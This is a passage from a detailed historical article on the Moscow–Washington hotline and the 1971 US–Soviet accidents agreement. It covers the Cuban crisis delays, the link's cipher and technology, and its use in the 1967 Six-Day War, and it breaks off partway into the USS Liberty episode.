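# The 1963 hotline and the 1971 US–Soviet Accidents Measures Agreement

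## Why the two governments wanted a direct line

The Moscow–Washington hotline, officially the Direct Communications Link, is a direct text link between the governments of the United States and Russia. American and Soviet diplomats agreed on it in Geneva on 20 June 1963, and it went into service on 30 August. It has never carried voice, although films and campaign advertisements show it as a red telephone. The first machines were teleprinters, which print at one end what an operator types at the other. On 30 September 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War, or the accidents agreement. They promised to guard against accidental or unauthorized use of their nuclear weapons and to tell each other about incidents they could not explain.

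Both governments feared an unintended nuclear war, and the hotline was their first joint response to that fear. The arms control scholar Steven Miller, in *Nuclear Hotlines* (2020), counts it as the first bilateral US–Soviet arms control agreement. Neither the hotline nor the 1971 agreement took any weapons out of service, and both governments went on building missiles and backing opposite sides in other countries' wars.

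### Three routes to an unwanted war

An unwanted nuclear war can start with accidental use, when a technical fault or human error causes a launch or detonation. It can start with unauthorized use, when someone orders or carries out a launch without the authority to do so. In Peter George's thriller *Red Alert* (1958), later the basis of the film *Dr. Strangelove*, an American general sends his bombers against the Soviet Union on his own decision. War can also start with a deliberate, authorized strike by leaders who wrongly believe that the enemy has attacked or is about to.

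These routes can overlap. A single stray missile is a catastrophe where it lands, but a government that mistakes it for the start of a mass attack may respond with its full arsenal. Thomas Schelling, a Harvard economist who later advised the Kennedy administration, reviewed the war novels of the day in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Meteors, Mischief, and War*. In one of them, Pat Frank's *Alas, Babylon*, Soviet leaders choose war partly because they believe their military advantage is temporary, and an air-to-air rocket that misses its target makes the crisis worse.

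A real incident also showed the value of a working communication channel. In November 1961 the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, the American bomber and missile force, lost contact with the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, which could have meant a broken cable or a destroyed radar. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, the command alerted all its bases in the United States, and B-52 crews started their engines with instructions not to take off without further orders. A B-52 already in the air near Thule then reached the station by radio and reported that there had been no attack. Contact had been lost because a motor overheated at a relay station in Colorado that carried all the supposedly independent telephone and telegraph routes.

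Missiles made all three routes more dangerous because they left less time to respond. A bomber needed many hours to fly between the two countries and could turn back, while an intercontinental missile takes about half an hour and cannot be recalled. After an accidental launch, the government at fault would have to find out what had happened, reach the other capital and persuade its leaders that the launch was a mistake before the warhead landed. After an unauthorized launch, it would also have to work out whether the culprit could fire again. Leaders who saw a possible attack on their radar might start a war by mistake if they launched immediately, but if they waited for proof, they might lose the missiles they needed to retaliate.

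Concern about accidental war lasted well beyond the 1960s. In *Accidental Nuclear War* (1986), Wallace, Crissey and Sennott used American data on false alarms of attack to estimate that a lengthy crisis would have about an even chance of producing one severe enough to trigger a strike. The estimate applies only if a government would launch on warning alone, so it does not measure the danger in 1962. They proposed dismantling the weapons with the shortest flight times and improving communication between the superpowers. In an earlier *New Left Review* article, *Accidental War*, Goldstein and Miller worried less about defective weapons than about the fallible people in charge of them.

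Diplomats came to use the term "confidence-building measure" for an arrangement that reduces misunderstanding between rivals without limiting their weapons. Examples include advance notice of a military exercise and a direct link between capitals. Such a measure mainly affects what the other side believes after a circuit fails or an officer disobeys orders; it cannot prevent either event. Schelling, whom Miller quotes, thought that setting up the hotline had some value in itself because it showed each government that the other took the need for prompt contact seriously. The weakness of such measures is that a government planning a surprise attack would also send reassuring messages.

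### How messages moved in October 1962

In October 1962, American reconnaissance aircraft photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, which officials called a quarantine. He and the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, bargained largely by letter.

The letters travelled through the usual diplomatic channels. According to EBSCO's *Hotline Is Adopted Between the United States and the Soviet Union*, a message from Khrushchev's office went to the Soviet foreign ministry, then to the American embassy in Moscow for translation, then to the State Department and finally to the White House. Embassy traffic between the capitals ran over commercial channels. A 1963 *New York Times* article, quoted in Dead Presidents Daily (2007), said that coding, transmission, decoding, translation and delivery often took hours. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador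 in Washington, later recalled that his staff would encipher a cable, call the Western Union telegraph company and wait for a bicycle messenger to collect it, hoping he would not dawdle on the way back.

Khrushchev's letter of 26 October, a long private appeal that pointed towards a settlement, shows which steps in sending a message took hours. The source note in the State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis and Aftermath* records when the embassy received the letter and when the translated text reached Washington. The cable heading in Khrushchev (1962), in *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, records the last step. Washington was seven hours behind Moscow.

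| Stage | Washington time, 26 October | Time since delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Messenger hands the letter to the US embassy in Moscow (4:43 p.m. there) | 9:43 a.m. | – |
| Time at the head of the embassy's cable (7 p.m. in Moscow) | 12 noon | 2 h 17 min |
| First section reaches the State Department | 6 p.m. | 8 h 17 min |
| Last section reaches the State Department | 9 p.m. | 11 h 17 min |
| State Department passes the text to the White House | 9:15 p.m. | 11 h 32 min |

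The letter took about twelve hours to reach Washington in full, not counting any time it spent in Soviet offices before the messenger set off. Popular accounts give a similar total but describe it as the time Washington took to receive and decode the letter. That is misleading, because the embassy in Moscow did the translation and much of the delay came before any text reached Washington. The longest gap was the six hours between the time on the cable and the arrival of its first section. Time magazine reported in 1963 that some exchanges had taken as long as seven hours, but this one took longer.

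On the morning of 27 October, before Kennedy had answered the first letter, Moscow broadcast a second with a stiffer demand, that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey. Kennedy's advisers were trying to infer Soviet intentions from the order of the messages, but the delays had made that order unclear. Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, noticed that Khrushchev's letter to Kennedy contradicted a statement Khrushchev had made to U Thant, the acting Secretary-General of the United Nations. McNamara thought the statement had come first, others thought the letter had, and he asked someone to check the time.

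The telegraph was only partly to blame for this. Khrushchev increased his demands between the two letters, and a faster line would have delivered the contradiction sooner. Kennedy's answer to the first letter is marked 8:05 p.m. on 27 October, some 23 hours after the last section of that letter had arrived. His advisers spent much of that interval arguing about what to say. A direct line could have saved most of the eleven and a half hours before the last section arrived.

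Meanwhile both governments improvised ways to communicate. On 26 October Alexander Fomin, a counselor at the Soviet embassy, urgently asked the ABC television correspondent John Scali to lunch. According to Scali's memorandum, reproduced in the State Department volume, Fomin asked whether Washington would be interested in a deal in which the Soviet Union would dismantle its bases in Cuba under United Nations supervision and the United States would pledge not to invade the island. He also gave Scali his home telephone number. That morning McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, had told colleagues that a subcommittee was already working on worldwide communications problems.

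By the end of the Cuban missile crisis, the press was the fastest channel between the two governments. The *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter* (1962) records that Kennedy's reply of 27 October went by cable to Moscow, by hand to the Soviet embassy in Washington, and to the newspapers. The next day the Soviet news agency TASS broadcast Khrushchev's acceptance, *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962), in English, and Kennedy answered before he had the official text. According to the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* (1962), the White House released his answer at 4:35 p.m., but the cable that carried it to Moscow bears the time 5:03 p.m., so the public could read the answer before the American embassy had a copy to deliver.

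Broadcasting is fast but public. A leader who bargains over the radio is also addressing his generals, allies and domestic opponents, which makes it harder for him to retreat or suggest a trade. Kennedy and Khrushchev had no channel that was both as fast as radio and as private as a letter.

### From a disarmament package to a single item

The idea of a direct link was older than the crisis. According to the State Department history in Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the Soviet Union was the first country to propose specific safeguards against surprise attack, in 1954, and it also voiced concern about accidental war. Western governments then pressed for a Conference of Experts on Surprise Attack, which met in Geneva in 1958 and ended without conclusive results. Miller dates the first proposals for a direct link to about that time.

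People inside and outside the US government promoted the idea. Gerard Smith, head of the State Department's policy planning staff, proposed a direct link. Jess Gorkin, editor of the Sunday magazine *Parade*, urged it on both presidential candidates in 1960, and on Khrushchev during a visit to the United States. Schelling had read *Red Alert* and sent about forty copies to colleagues. Early in 1961 he chaired a government panel that studied how a war might begin through error or surprise, and was astonished to find that the White House and the Kremlin had no direct and secure means of contact. He wanted the link to help end a war as well as prevent one, because the two leaderships would have to be able to talk to stop a war that neither side wanted.

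Objections from the State Department, the armed forces and the Kremlin, some of them sound, held the proposal back. In April 1961, Central Intelligence Agency analysts assessed a telephone line between the two leaders in *Implications of a Direct Telephone Link* (1961). They thought it would help most if a single missile or bomber escaped control and headed for the other country. The leader whose weapon it was could warn the other, who would probably believe him because nobody would sensibly start a war with one weapon and announce it. The leader who received the warning could then put his forces on alert instead of striking first in panic.

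A draft of 17 April for the CIA's *Implications of a Direct Telephone Link* was much less hopeful about using the line when an attack was suspected, because an American president would expect Moscow to send reassurances even if a surprise attack were on its way. It suggested that, instead of asking Khrushchev whether he was attacking, the president should tell him what had aroused suspicion and say that American bombers were taking off as a precaution. If an attack was under way, Khrushchev might still call it off. If not, he would be inclined to read the American alert as defensive, and could alert his own forces in turn. The president would not need to trust anything Khrushchev said, which answers much of the objection that assurances given over the line could be false.

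The analysts also worried about the political effects of a direct line. Governments in a crisis often keep their intentions vague on purpose, and a line might let one leader demand answers that the other did not want to give. Khrushchev might call to complain whenever an American reconnaissance aircraft flew near Soviet territory. They concluded that in tense times the link might even add to misunderstanding. But they were assessing a telephone line, and some of the practical difficulties they listed, such as interpreting between languages and finding a leader at his desk, matter less for written messages. Kennedy came to prefer text. Time reported that he feared a few heated words over a telephone might lead to war.

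By the middle of 1962 both governments had formally proposed better communications between their leaders. In September 1961 Kennedy had presented a disarmament programme to the United Nations with a section on reducing the risk of war. It included advance notice of military manoeuvres, observation posts at transport centres and air bases, and a commission that would study, among other things, "failure of communication". In April 1962 the United States added rapid and reliable communications between heads of government to its draft treaty at the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee, the standing conference in Geneva. The Soviet draft treaty of that March had no such provision, but on 16 July Soviet negotiators amended it to include improved communications between leaders, along with exchanges of military missions and a ban on joint manoeuvres by two or more states. However, according to the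 history in Atomic Archive, the Soviet government would not separate these measures from the rest of its programme for general and complete disarmament.

Kennedy was in no hurry either. When a reporter asked him a week later, on 23 July, about progress towards a direct line to Khrushchev, he replied that communications were not the problem at that moment: "We understand each other, but we differ" (*The President's News Conference*, 1962). His answer was reasonable, since poor communications had not caused the quarrel over Berlin, that day's subject, and did not cause the Soviet decision to put missiles in Cuba. Three months later, in the crisis over those missiles, he learned that a real difference of interest is much harder to manage when each answer takes half a day.

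The letters that closed the crisis discussed disarmament. In the passages quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, Khrushchev wrote of prohibiting nuclear weapons and of general disarmament, and Kennedy of a test ban and of halting the spread of nuclear weapons. Neither passage mentions a direct line. The idea came up again on 12 December 1962, when the United States submitted a working paper in Geneva titled "Reduction of the Risk of War Through Accident, Miscalculation, or Failure of Communication". American officials argued that in a crisis a government could mistake an accident or an unauthorized act for a deliberate one and respond quickly and disproportionately. They proposed several measures, including communications links between major capitals, and offered to take them up together or one at a time. They declined to list in advance every situation in which leaders might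 use a link, but said it should generally be kept for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving too fast for normal consultation.

On 5 April 1963 the Soviet Union accepted the link without the disarmament treaty. This surprised officials in Washington, who, Miller reports, attributed it to the Cuban crisis. Fear explains why Moscow wanted a line, and what the line involved helps to explain why Moscow could get one while nearly everything else in Geneva was deadlocked. Observation posts at air bases would have put foreign officers on Soviet soil. Advance notice of manoeuvres would have revealed military plans, and a ban on joint manoeuvres would have hampered alliances. Inspection was also a problem in the test ban talks, and Kennedy said at his July news conference that the United States was not proposing to enforce a ban without going into the Soviet Union. A direct line raised none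 of these difficulties. It left both arsenals unchanged and gave each side the same thing. Neither government had to trust the other to comply, because either could test the line by sending a message.

The two governments then took eleven weeks to reach agreement. According to EBSCO, they held nineteen meetings, which mostly produced a technical annex on routes, equipment and costs. Charles Stelle signed for the United States and Semyon Tsarapkin for the Soviet Union. The main text, reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963), is only a few sentences long. It reserves the link for "use in time of emergency" and makes each government responsible for arrangements on its own territory, for keeping the link running and for delivering messages promptly to its own head of government. It does not oblige anyone to send a message. The *White House Announcement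 of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow* (1963) presents the link only as a first step against war "by accident or miscalculation".

### Objections at home

The hotline was a small step, but Republicans still criticized it. In their 1964 national platform, they accused the Kennedy administration of seeking accommodation with Communism without adequate safeguards or compensating gains. They said it had alienated allies by opening a hotline "first with a sworn enemy rather than with a proven friend", and they compared its general course to the one that began at Munich, where Britain and France gave way to Hitler in 1938.

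The demand for compensating gains was misplaced, because the line gave Moscow nothing that Washington did not also get. An emergency line is also more useful with an enemy than with a friend, since the enemy's missiles are the ones that might be launched by mistake. The complaint about allies had more substance. The CIA analysts had predicted in 1961 that the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, and the French president, Charles de Gaulle, would dislike a direct line, because it might encourage the two superpowers to settle NATO's business between themselves. They expected it to cause Moscow similar trouble with China, whose leaders already resented Soviet dealings with Washington. In their draft they suggested consulting NATO beforehand, and thought that some allies might even favour the idea. Two allies later set up their own hotlines with Moscow, France in 1966 and Britain in 1967.

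## How the hotline was built and run

The *Memorandum of Understanding* between the United States and the Soviet Union, written in Geneva, contained a few sentences of commitments, with the technical details in an annex. The annex provided for two telegraph circuits, open day and night, each able to carry traffic in both directions at once. A cable circuit ran from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow and carried the governments' messages. A radio circuit ran through Tangier in Morocco, and the operators used it to discuss running the link. If the cable failed, they were to move the governments' messages to the radio circuit, and each terminal needed equipment to switch quickly.

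The memorandum required each government to keep the link running on its own territory, deliver messages promptly, and name an agency responsible for maintenance. It gave neither government a right to inspect the other's terminal. It also placed no duties on Britain, Denmark, Sweden or Finland, although the cable crossed all four.

The two governments shared the costs evenly. The United States rented the cable from Washington to London, the Soviet Union rented the stretch from Moscow to Helsinki, and they split the rent for the stretch between London and Helsinki. On the radio circuit, each paid for the messages it sent. They also swapped teleprinters free of charge, four sets each way, with a year's spare parts and the manuals. Each government would write in its own language, so the Pentagon needed machines that printed Cyrillic and Moscow needed machines that printed Latin letters.

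According to Peter Koop's detailed technical history, *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), the American machines left for Moscow on 13 July 1963 on the diplomat Averell Harriman's plane, and the Soviet machines, made in East Germany, reached Washington on 20 August. On 30 August the Americans opened the line with the typist's sentence about a quick brown fox, which uses every letter of the alphabet. The Soviet operators replied with a description of the sun setting over Moscow.

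### A cipher machine that enemies could share

Both governments wanted to keep their messages secret from everyone else, but neither wanted to show the other how it protected its own secrets. One-time tape let them do both. A teleprinter of the period sent each character as five electrical pulses, which engineers write as ones and zeros. The letter A, for instance, is 11000. The cipher machine read a second paper tape, punched with random characters, and compared the two streams pulse by pulse. Where the pulses matched it sent a 0, and where they differed it sent a 1. Mathematicians call this operation exclusive-or and write it ⊕. If the random tape had 10110 at that point, the machine sent

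11000 ⊕ 10110 = 01110.

The machine at the other end held a copy of the same tape and repeated the operation, which restored the original letter:

01110 ⊕ 10110 = 11000.

An eavesdropper who recorded 01110 learned nothing from it. For every letter the sender might have typed, exactly one key character would have produced that signal. For example, a key of 11101 would have turned B, which is 10011, into 01110. If the tape is truly random, all keys are equally likely, so an intercepted message of a hundred characters could be any message of that length, and more computing power does not help. But if operators use the same stretch of tape twice, a codebreaker can combine the two intercepted messages to cancel the key. This leaves the two texts mixed only with each other, and the codebreaker can often separate them. The operators therefore destroyed each tape after use.

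The secrecy of the messages depended entirely on the tape, so the machine could be an ordinary commercial product. The negotiators chose the ETCRRM II, which a factory in Oslo sold for about $1,000. Crypto Museum's *Washington-Moscow Hotline* attributes the choice to the Norwegian maker's reputation for neutrality. The maker was less neutral than that suggests, since the factory belonged to the American company ITT and Norway was a member of NATO. But its loyalties mattered much less than they would have with a cipher that relied on a secret design. The Soviet Union bought its four machines from the United States and learned nothing from them about American codes.

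Each government made the key tapes for the messages it would send. Couriers took copies to its embassy in the other capital, and the embassy delivered them to the terminal there. Crypto Museum reports that the Soviet side insisted on making its own keys. Under this arrangement, neither government had to trust the other's random numbers. The system used a lot of tape, because every message, including tests, used up a length of key tape equal to its own, so couriers had to keep delivering more.

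### From one desk to the other

*Communications Between the US and USSR In Time of Crisis* (1977), a declassified U.S. Defense Department paper written for the president's national security adviser, gives the best description of how a hotline message traveled. By 1977 the American end was in the National Military Command Center, the Pentagon's war room.

The president approved the English text of each message, either directly or through the secretary of state, the secretary of defense or the national security adviser. White House staff then sent the text to the Pentagon by secure facsimile, teletype, telephone or courier. Before releasing it, the officer in charge of the command center had to call the White House Situation Room to confirm that the text was genuine and that the president had approved it. He also had the door of the terminal room locked, according to the Associated Press' *Hot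 Line* (1985). An operator then typed the message into a machine that enciphered it as he went. Two or three sentences about a nuclear emergency could reach Moscow within five minutes of the president's approval. The Pentagon attributed this speed partly to the operators at the two ends, who dealt with each other every hour and had built a good working relationship.

In Moscow the operators deciphered the signal with the American tape, and Soviet translators put the English into Russian. The Pentagon paper describes the procedure for then getting the message to Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, as unknown, though experience suggested that it was extremely fast. The Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* places the machines in the Kremlin, but Brezhnev once told American journalists that they were on the other side of Red Square, in the Communist Party's headquarters. The memorandum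 left delivery entirely to the receiving government, so the sender could test the circuit but had to trust the other government to deliver the message.

A Soviet message travelled the same way in reverse and arrived in Russian. The command center alerted the Situation Room while a military officer titled Presidential Translator read the text. If the message was urgent enough, Koop writes, he could immediately give the president an oral translation over a secure telephone. Otherwise he sent a rough written translation and later worked out a final one with State Department translators. The Pentagon put the usual translation time for official messages at about ten minutes. Because the receiving side did the translating, the sender's exact words were always on file, and the Americans also forwarded the Russian original to the White House.

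The hotline's first teleprinters printed 66 words a minute, so Khrushchev's letter of 26 October 1962, at roughly 3,000 words, would have taken about three-quarters of an hour to arrive. The embassy and the telegraph companies took more than eleven hours to get it to the White House. Translating such a long text would have taken well over ten minutes, but the whole process would still have fitted into an afternoon.

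The American planners ran the line to the Pentagon but overlooked connecting it to the White House. McNamara had assumed it ended there, and he discovered the mistake in 1967, when the first Soviet message of the Six-Day War came in. He ordered an improvised connection, and the White House later got its own terminal. A third terminal was at the reserve command center inside Raven Rock Mountain, near the Maryland–Pennsylvania border.

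President Ronald Reagan set out the rules for all three terminals in *National Security Decision Directive Number 186* (1985). The White House terminal could lock out the others. Two people had to take part in releasing any message, to prevent accidental sending. Only the president could disclose that the link had been used. The two-person rule resembles the precautions that armed forces take with nuclear weapons, and the reason is similar. A mistaken message over a channel that leaders are bound to take seriously could itself set off a crisis.

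### Why text and not voice

In 1963, technical limits alone were enough to rule out a telephone, because engineers could hardly encrypt speech well enough for heads of government. Better methods appeared from the mid-1970s, but they relied on secret national algorithms that neither government would have shared with the other. Telegraph pulses, by contrast, were well suited to encryption with one-time tape.

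Officials also believed that text was safer. A live interpreter can make a mistake, and a listener can mistake impatience for a threat. A written message gives the recipient time to translate it properly, consult advisers and write an answer. Michael Bohn, a former manager of the Situation Room, said in The Moscow Times' *50 Years Later, U.S.-Moscow Hotline Still Relevant* that writing something out also slows a leader down and makes him think twice. Text also leaves both governments with the same record, which Kennedy's advisers would have welcomed when they were trying to work out which of Khrushchev's statements had come first.

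Leaders have still moved towards using the telephone. Bohn dates the change to the presidency of George H. W. Bush, and since 1990 a separate Direct Voice Link has connected the two presidents' offices. Staff usually schedule calls in advance so that interpreters can be present. This meets part of the objection to voice calls but loses some of the speed that makes a telephone attractive in an emergency. The written link remained the two governments' designated channel for crises.

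### Hourly tests and broken cables

Washington sent a test message every even hour and Moscow every odd hour, so that a dead circuit would not go unnoticed for long even if the hotline went unused for years. The two sides agreed to keep politics out of the texts. The Associated Press found that the Americans had sent the rules of golf, a game the Soviet operators did not play, so the message tested the translators as well as the equipment. The Soviets had sent an encyclopedia's account of seventeenth-century Russian hairstyles.

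Glenn Nordin, an Army translator who served on the link from September 1963 to February 1966, used passages from an American geography schoolbook. In *Hotline, now 50 years old, continues to promote dialog with Russians* (Vergun 2013), he said that each team had an officer translator, an enlisted translator and a teletype operator. The teams had so little real traffic that their superiors also gave them the command center's daily summary to edit.

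The cable broke several times. Cryptolog (1983), an internal magazine of the National Security Agency, lists four accidents, without dates: a fire in a Baltimore manhole put the line out of service, a farmer in Finland dug up the cable with his tractor, a bulldozer cut it in Copenhagen, and a fishing trawler cut it at sea. Nordin recalled that the Finnish break caused his team "some concern", which suggests that it happened during his service.

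According to Cryptolog, the radio backup provided for in the annex took over after each accident, but radio suffered from atmospheric interference. A government could also easily have cut the cable on purpose, and in a crisis neither capital could have been sure at first whether a plough or an attack had broken the connection. The loss of contact with Thule in 1961 had already shown how such a fault could alarm a military command.

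### Satellites

The two governments dealt with this weakness in a separate agreement, signed on 30 September 1971, the same day as the accidents agreement. It grew out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which had begun in 1969. According to the Federation of American Scientists, when the two delegations set up a working group on nuclear accidents, they also set up one to improve the hotline.

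Under the *Annex to the Agreement Between the United States of America* and the Soviet Union, each government supplied one satellite circuit. The American circuit used Intelsat, a commercial system, and the Soviet circuit used Molniya II. Each country built a ground station for the other's satellites and paid its own costs. The agreement also allowed each country to have several terminals, with only one connected at a time, so that losing one building would not necessarily cut the line. The original circuits stayed in use until both sides were satisfied with the new ones.

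Intelsat's satellites orbited above the equator, out of view of stations in the far north of the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers had therefore put the Molniya satellites into elongated orbits that rose to nearly 25,000 miles over the northern hemisphere and dipped to about 300 miles over the southern. Each satellite was visible from both countries for about eight hours at a time, and the hotline used four in rotation. At the American station at Fort Detrick, Maryland, one of two 60-foot antennas tracked the current satellite while the other turned to find the next. The handover happened about every six hours and interrupted the circuit for 14 to 20 seconds.

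The satellites officially entered service on 16 January 1978, more than six years after the signing. Construction at Fort Detrick finished in April 1974, and a long period of testing followed. The delay was less serious because the satellite circuits were highly reliable and available if needed before their official start, according to the Pentagon paper, and because cable traffic by then ran over several routes, with two transatlantic cables to London and another to Rome.

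Trawlers and bulldozers in other countries could not cut the new satellite circuits. The governments closed the radio circuit and kept the cable as a backup. The terminals sent every message over the cable and both satellite systems at once, so nobody had to notice a failure and switch circuits. The hotline still used telephone cables on the ground between Fort Detrick and the Pentagon.

Cryptolog reports only 35 minutes of lost service for 1983. The station's longest outage to that point came on 27 July 1982, when lightning struck inside the fence, and technicians restored service within seven minutes by operating the equipment by hand. The two governments' requirements counted any interruption longer than five thousandths of a second as a failure, and even so the system ran for an average of almost 35 days between failures. Those figures cover only the circuits, while communication between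 the leaders also depended on people on both sides.

### Pictures, then e-mail

The satellites made the link more reliable but no faster, because the engineers had kept the old speed of 66 words a minute. New teleprinters and West German cipher machines replaced ageing equipment in 1980, but the speed stayed the same. Text alone was also a poor way to describe the position of a stray aircraft or submarine. In May 1983, after a study ordered by Congress on ways to reduce the risk of nuclear war, Reagan proposed adding fax. Four rounds of talks led to an exchange of notes on 17 July 1984.

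The U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between The United States of America* and the Soviet Union keeps the old encryption principle but uses new equipment. The random key now came on floppy disks, and a small computer combined it with the digital signal from the fax machine. In a departure from earlier practice, the United States supplied the key material for both sides until Soviet engineers could produce their own disks. It also sold the Soviet Union the fax machines and security devices.

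In 1963, using a $1,000 machine had avoided concerns about sensitive technology, but twenty years later even a modest upgrade raised the question of what else the computers could be used for. A State Department source told the Associated Press that the Soviet negotiators were asking for more advanced technology than the hotline needed, and that the Americans often had to consult their security experts.

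Technicians installed the equipment in 1985, and the fax service became operational in 1986, allowing leaders to send maps, charts and drawings. The Associated Press reported that officials expected messages to travel three times as fast, while Crypto Museum puts the improvement at about twelve times. At the same time, the Soviet Union moved its circuit to a satellite that stayed over one point on the equator, which ended the regular handovers at Fort Detrick. The operators ran fax and teletype side by side until 1988, when they shut the teletype down.

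By the 1990s the hotline was one of several links. The voice line had opened, and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, created in 1987 for routine notifications, had their own network with identical equipment. Russian officials proposed merging all of these links into a single secure digital network. In the White House's *Presidential Review Directive/NSC-51* (1995), the national security adviser, Anthony Lake, asked officials to study the proposal and consider whether the United States still needed the hotline. Merging the links would have saved money and reduced duplication. The case for a separate hotline is that routine traffic cannot crowd it, and that a fault in a shared network could cut off every channel at once.

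The hotline stayed in use, though it came to share more of its infrastructure. On 1 January 2008 a dedicated computer network went into service, with e-mail for the leaders' messages and a chat program for the operators. It ran over two satellite links and a new fibre-optic cable, which replaced the old backup cable. Transmission became almost instantaneous. The remaining delay came from people drafting, approving and translating messages and deciding how to answer, which had also taken up much of the time in October 1962.

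### The link in 2025 and 2026

There is little public information about the hotline's present condition, and some of it conflicts. Russia Matters' *U.S.-Russian and Multilateral Agreements to Prevent War* listed the 1963 memorandum as still in force in January 2020. In November 2024, after Ukraine fired American long-range missiles into Russia, reporters asked the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, about the hotline. According to *Kremlin spokesman* (2024), a summary by the Azerbaijani agency Report of an interview with TASS, he said that the channel from the Cuban crisis was no longer active and that the presidents now had a special protected one, with video. StratNews Global's *Kremlin Says Russia-U.S. Hotline For Crisis Not In Use*, which relied on the Russian agency RIA, instead reported him as saying that the newer channel was not in use.

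The two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look, because Report also quotes Peskov as saying that there had been no recent contacts over the new channel. The old and new systems also overlap. According to Crypto Museum, the voice link runs over the same satellites as the hotline, joined a secure computer network in 2008 and later gained video, which Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin used in December 2021. Peskov's statement that presidents no longer use the old line does not imply that technicians have disconnected it.

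On 24 June 2026 the Russian foreign ministry said that hotlines between Russia and the United States were still working, as Moskva 24 reported in *Russian Foreign Ministry Says Hotlines Between Russia and the US Keep Working* (2026). "Hotlines" could refer to the 1963 link, the voice link and the line between the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers. The most likely reading is that the written hotline still works but the two presidents prefer to talk by other means.

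## How leaders used the hotline in crises

For almost four years the operators sent each other little besides test messages. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Role of Crisis Communications in the Russo-Ukrainian War* lists a use after Kennedy's assassination in November 1963, but the State Department dates the first substantive message to 5 June 1967. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, sent it to President Lyndon Johnson a few hours after Israel went to war with Egypt, and it reached Washington at 7:59 a.m. By 10 June the two men had exchanged 20 messages. The State Department later published the texts and the operators' time stamps, which show almost minute by minute when the two leaders explained themselves, bargained and made threats.

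### The Six-Day War, 5–7 June 1967

Neither Johnson nor Kosygin used the hotline in the three weeks before the Six-Day War of June 1967. In mid-May Egypt expelled the United Nations troops from the Sinai Peninsula, and on 23 May it closed the Straits of Tiran, Israel's outlet to the Red Sea. Washington backed Israel, and Moscow backed Egypt and Syria. *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* (Simon and Simon, 2020) recounts that Johnson wrote to Kosygin on 22 May and waited five days for an answer. Kosygin's reply warned that the Soviet Union would help the victims of any Israeli aggression. He did not answer Johnson's next letter.

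In a hotline message on June 5, 1967, Kosygin proposed that both governments work for an immediate end to the Six-Day War, and he asked Johnson to use his influence with Israel. He also asked whether Johnson was personally at the machine, a question the Soviet side repeated, as Llewellyn Thompson, the American ambassador in Moscow, recalled in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Johnson was still upstairs. McNamara had telephoned him at 7:57 to say that Kosygin wanted to speak to him, according to the notes accompanying Kosygin (1967), *Original hotline message, Kosygin to LBJ, 6/5/67, 7.47 AM*. While waiting for Johnson, American officials used the line to resend a letter from Secretary of State Dean Rusk to the Soviet foreign minister. That letter may be why Simon and Simon count 19 messages between the leaders and the State Department counts 20.

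Johnson's first reply, *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, went out at 8:57. In it, he agreed that great states had a duty to end the fighting quickly and promised to use American influence. The American operators had asked their Moscow colleagues how to address Kosygin, and on their advice they sent the message to "Comrade Kosygin". The planners had chosen text partly to avoid misunderstandings of tone, but this greeting caused one. Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador, who was at the Moscow end that day, later told Thompson that the Russians had wondered whether the president was making fun of them, though he himself had guessed what had happened.

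At 10:02 a.m. on 6 June, Johnson asked Kosygin to support a Security Council resolution calling for a cease-fire and a prompt withdrawal behind the old armistice lines. Kosygin took more than eight hours to reply. Meanwhile, the Soviet delegate in New York, Nikolai Fedorenko, accepted a cease-fire with no withdrawal, which suited Israel because its troops were advancing. Johnson's advisers were surprised and elated. Thompson thought they would probably have settled for the version with withdrawal, but they all agreed to take Fedorenko's version. That evening Johnson wrote to Kosygin, noting that their ambassadors had agreed on the short resolution. Thompson's explanation was that the Russians had a communications problem, apparently with their own delegation.

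Simon and Simon read the evening's exchange more charitably, as Kosygin taking the trouble to tell Johnson personally that Moscow had dropped its demand for withdrawal. Whichever reading is right, the hotline did not cause the delay. According to the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*, Kosygin's message took three minutes to transmit and reached Johnson five minutes later. The hotline could not help Moscow coordinate with its diplomats in New York, and the Soviets, whose internal communications were slower, lost ground in the bargaining that day.

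Johnson also used the morning message to deny accusations by Egypt and the Soviet press that the United States was taking part in the Israeli attack. He said the Soviet coverage puzzled him, since he had only pressed for restraint, and suggested that Kosygin check where the American fleet was and correct the Egyptians. Kosygin did so when the Egyptian ambassador repeated the charge, answering that Soviet intelligence had seen no unusual activity and that Johnson had personally given his word. Johnson's denial was useful, but Kosygin did not have to rely on it alone because he had his own intelligence to support it.

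### Explaining the aircraft: the *Liberty*

On 8 June Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship off the Egyptian coast. The US Sixth Fleet in the Mediterranean ordered two carriers to launch eight armed attack aircraft with a fighter escort. Soviet observers would soon have seen American warplanes flying towards Egypt, two days after Johnson had assured Kosygin that the United States was not in the war.

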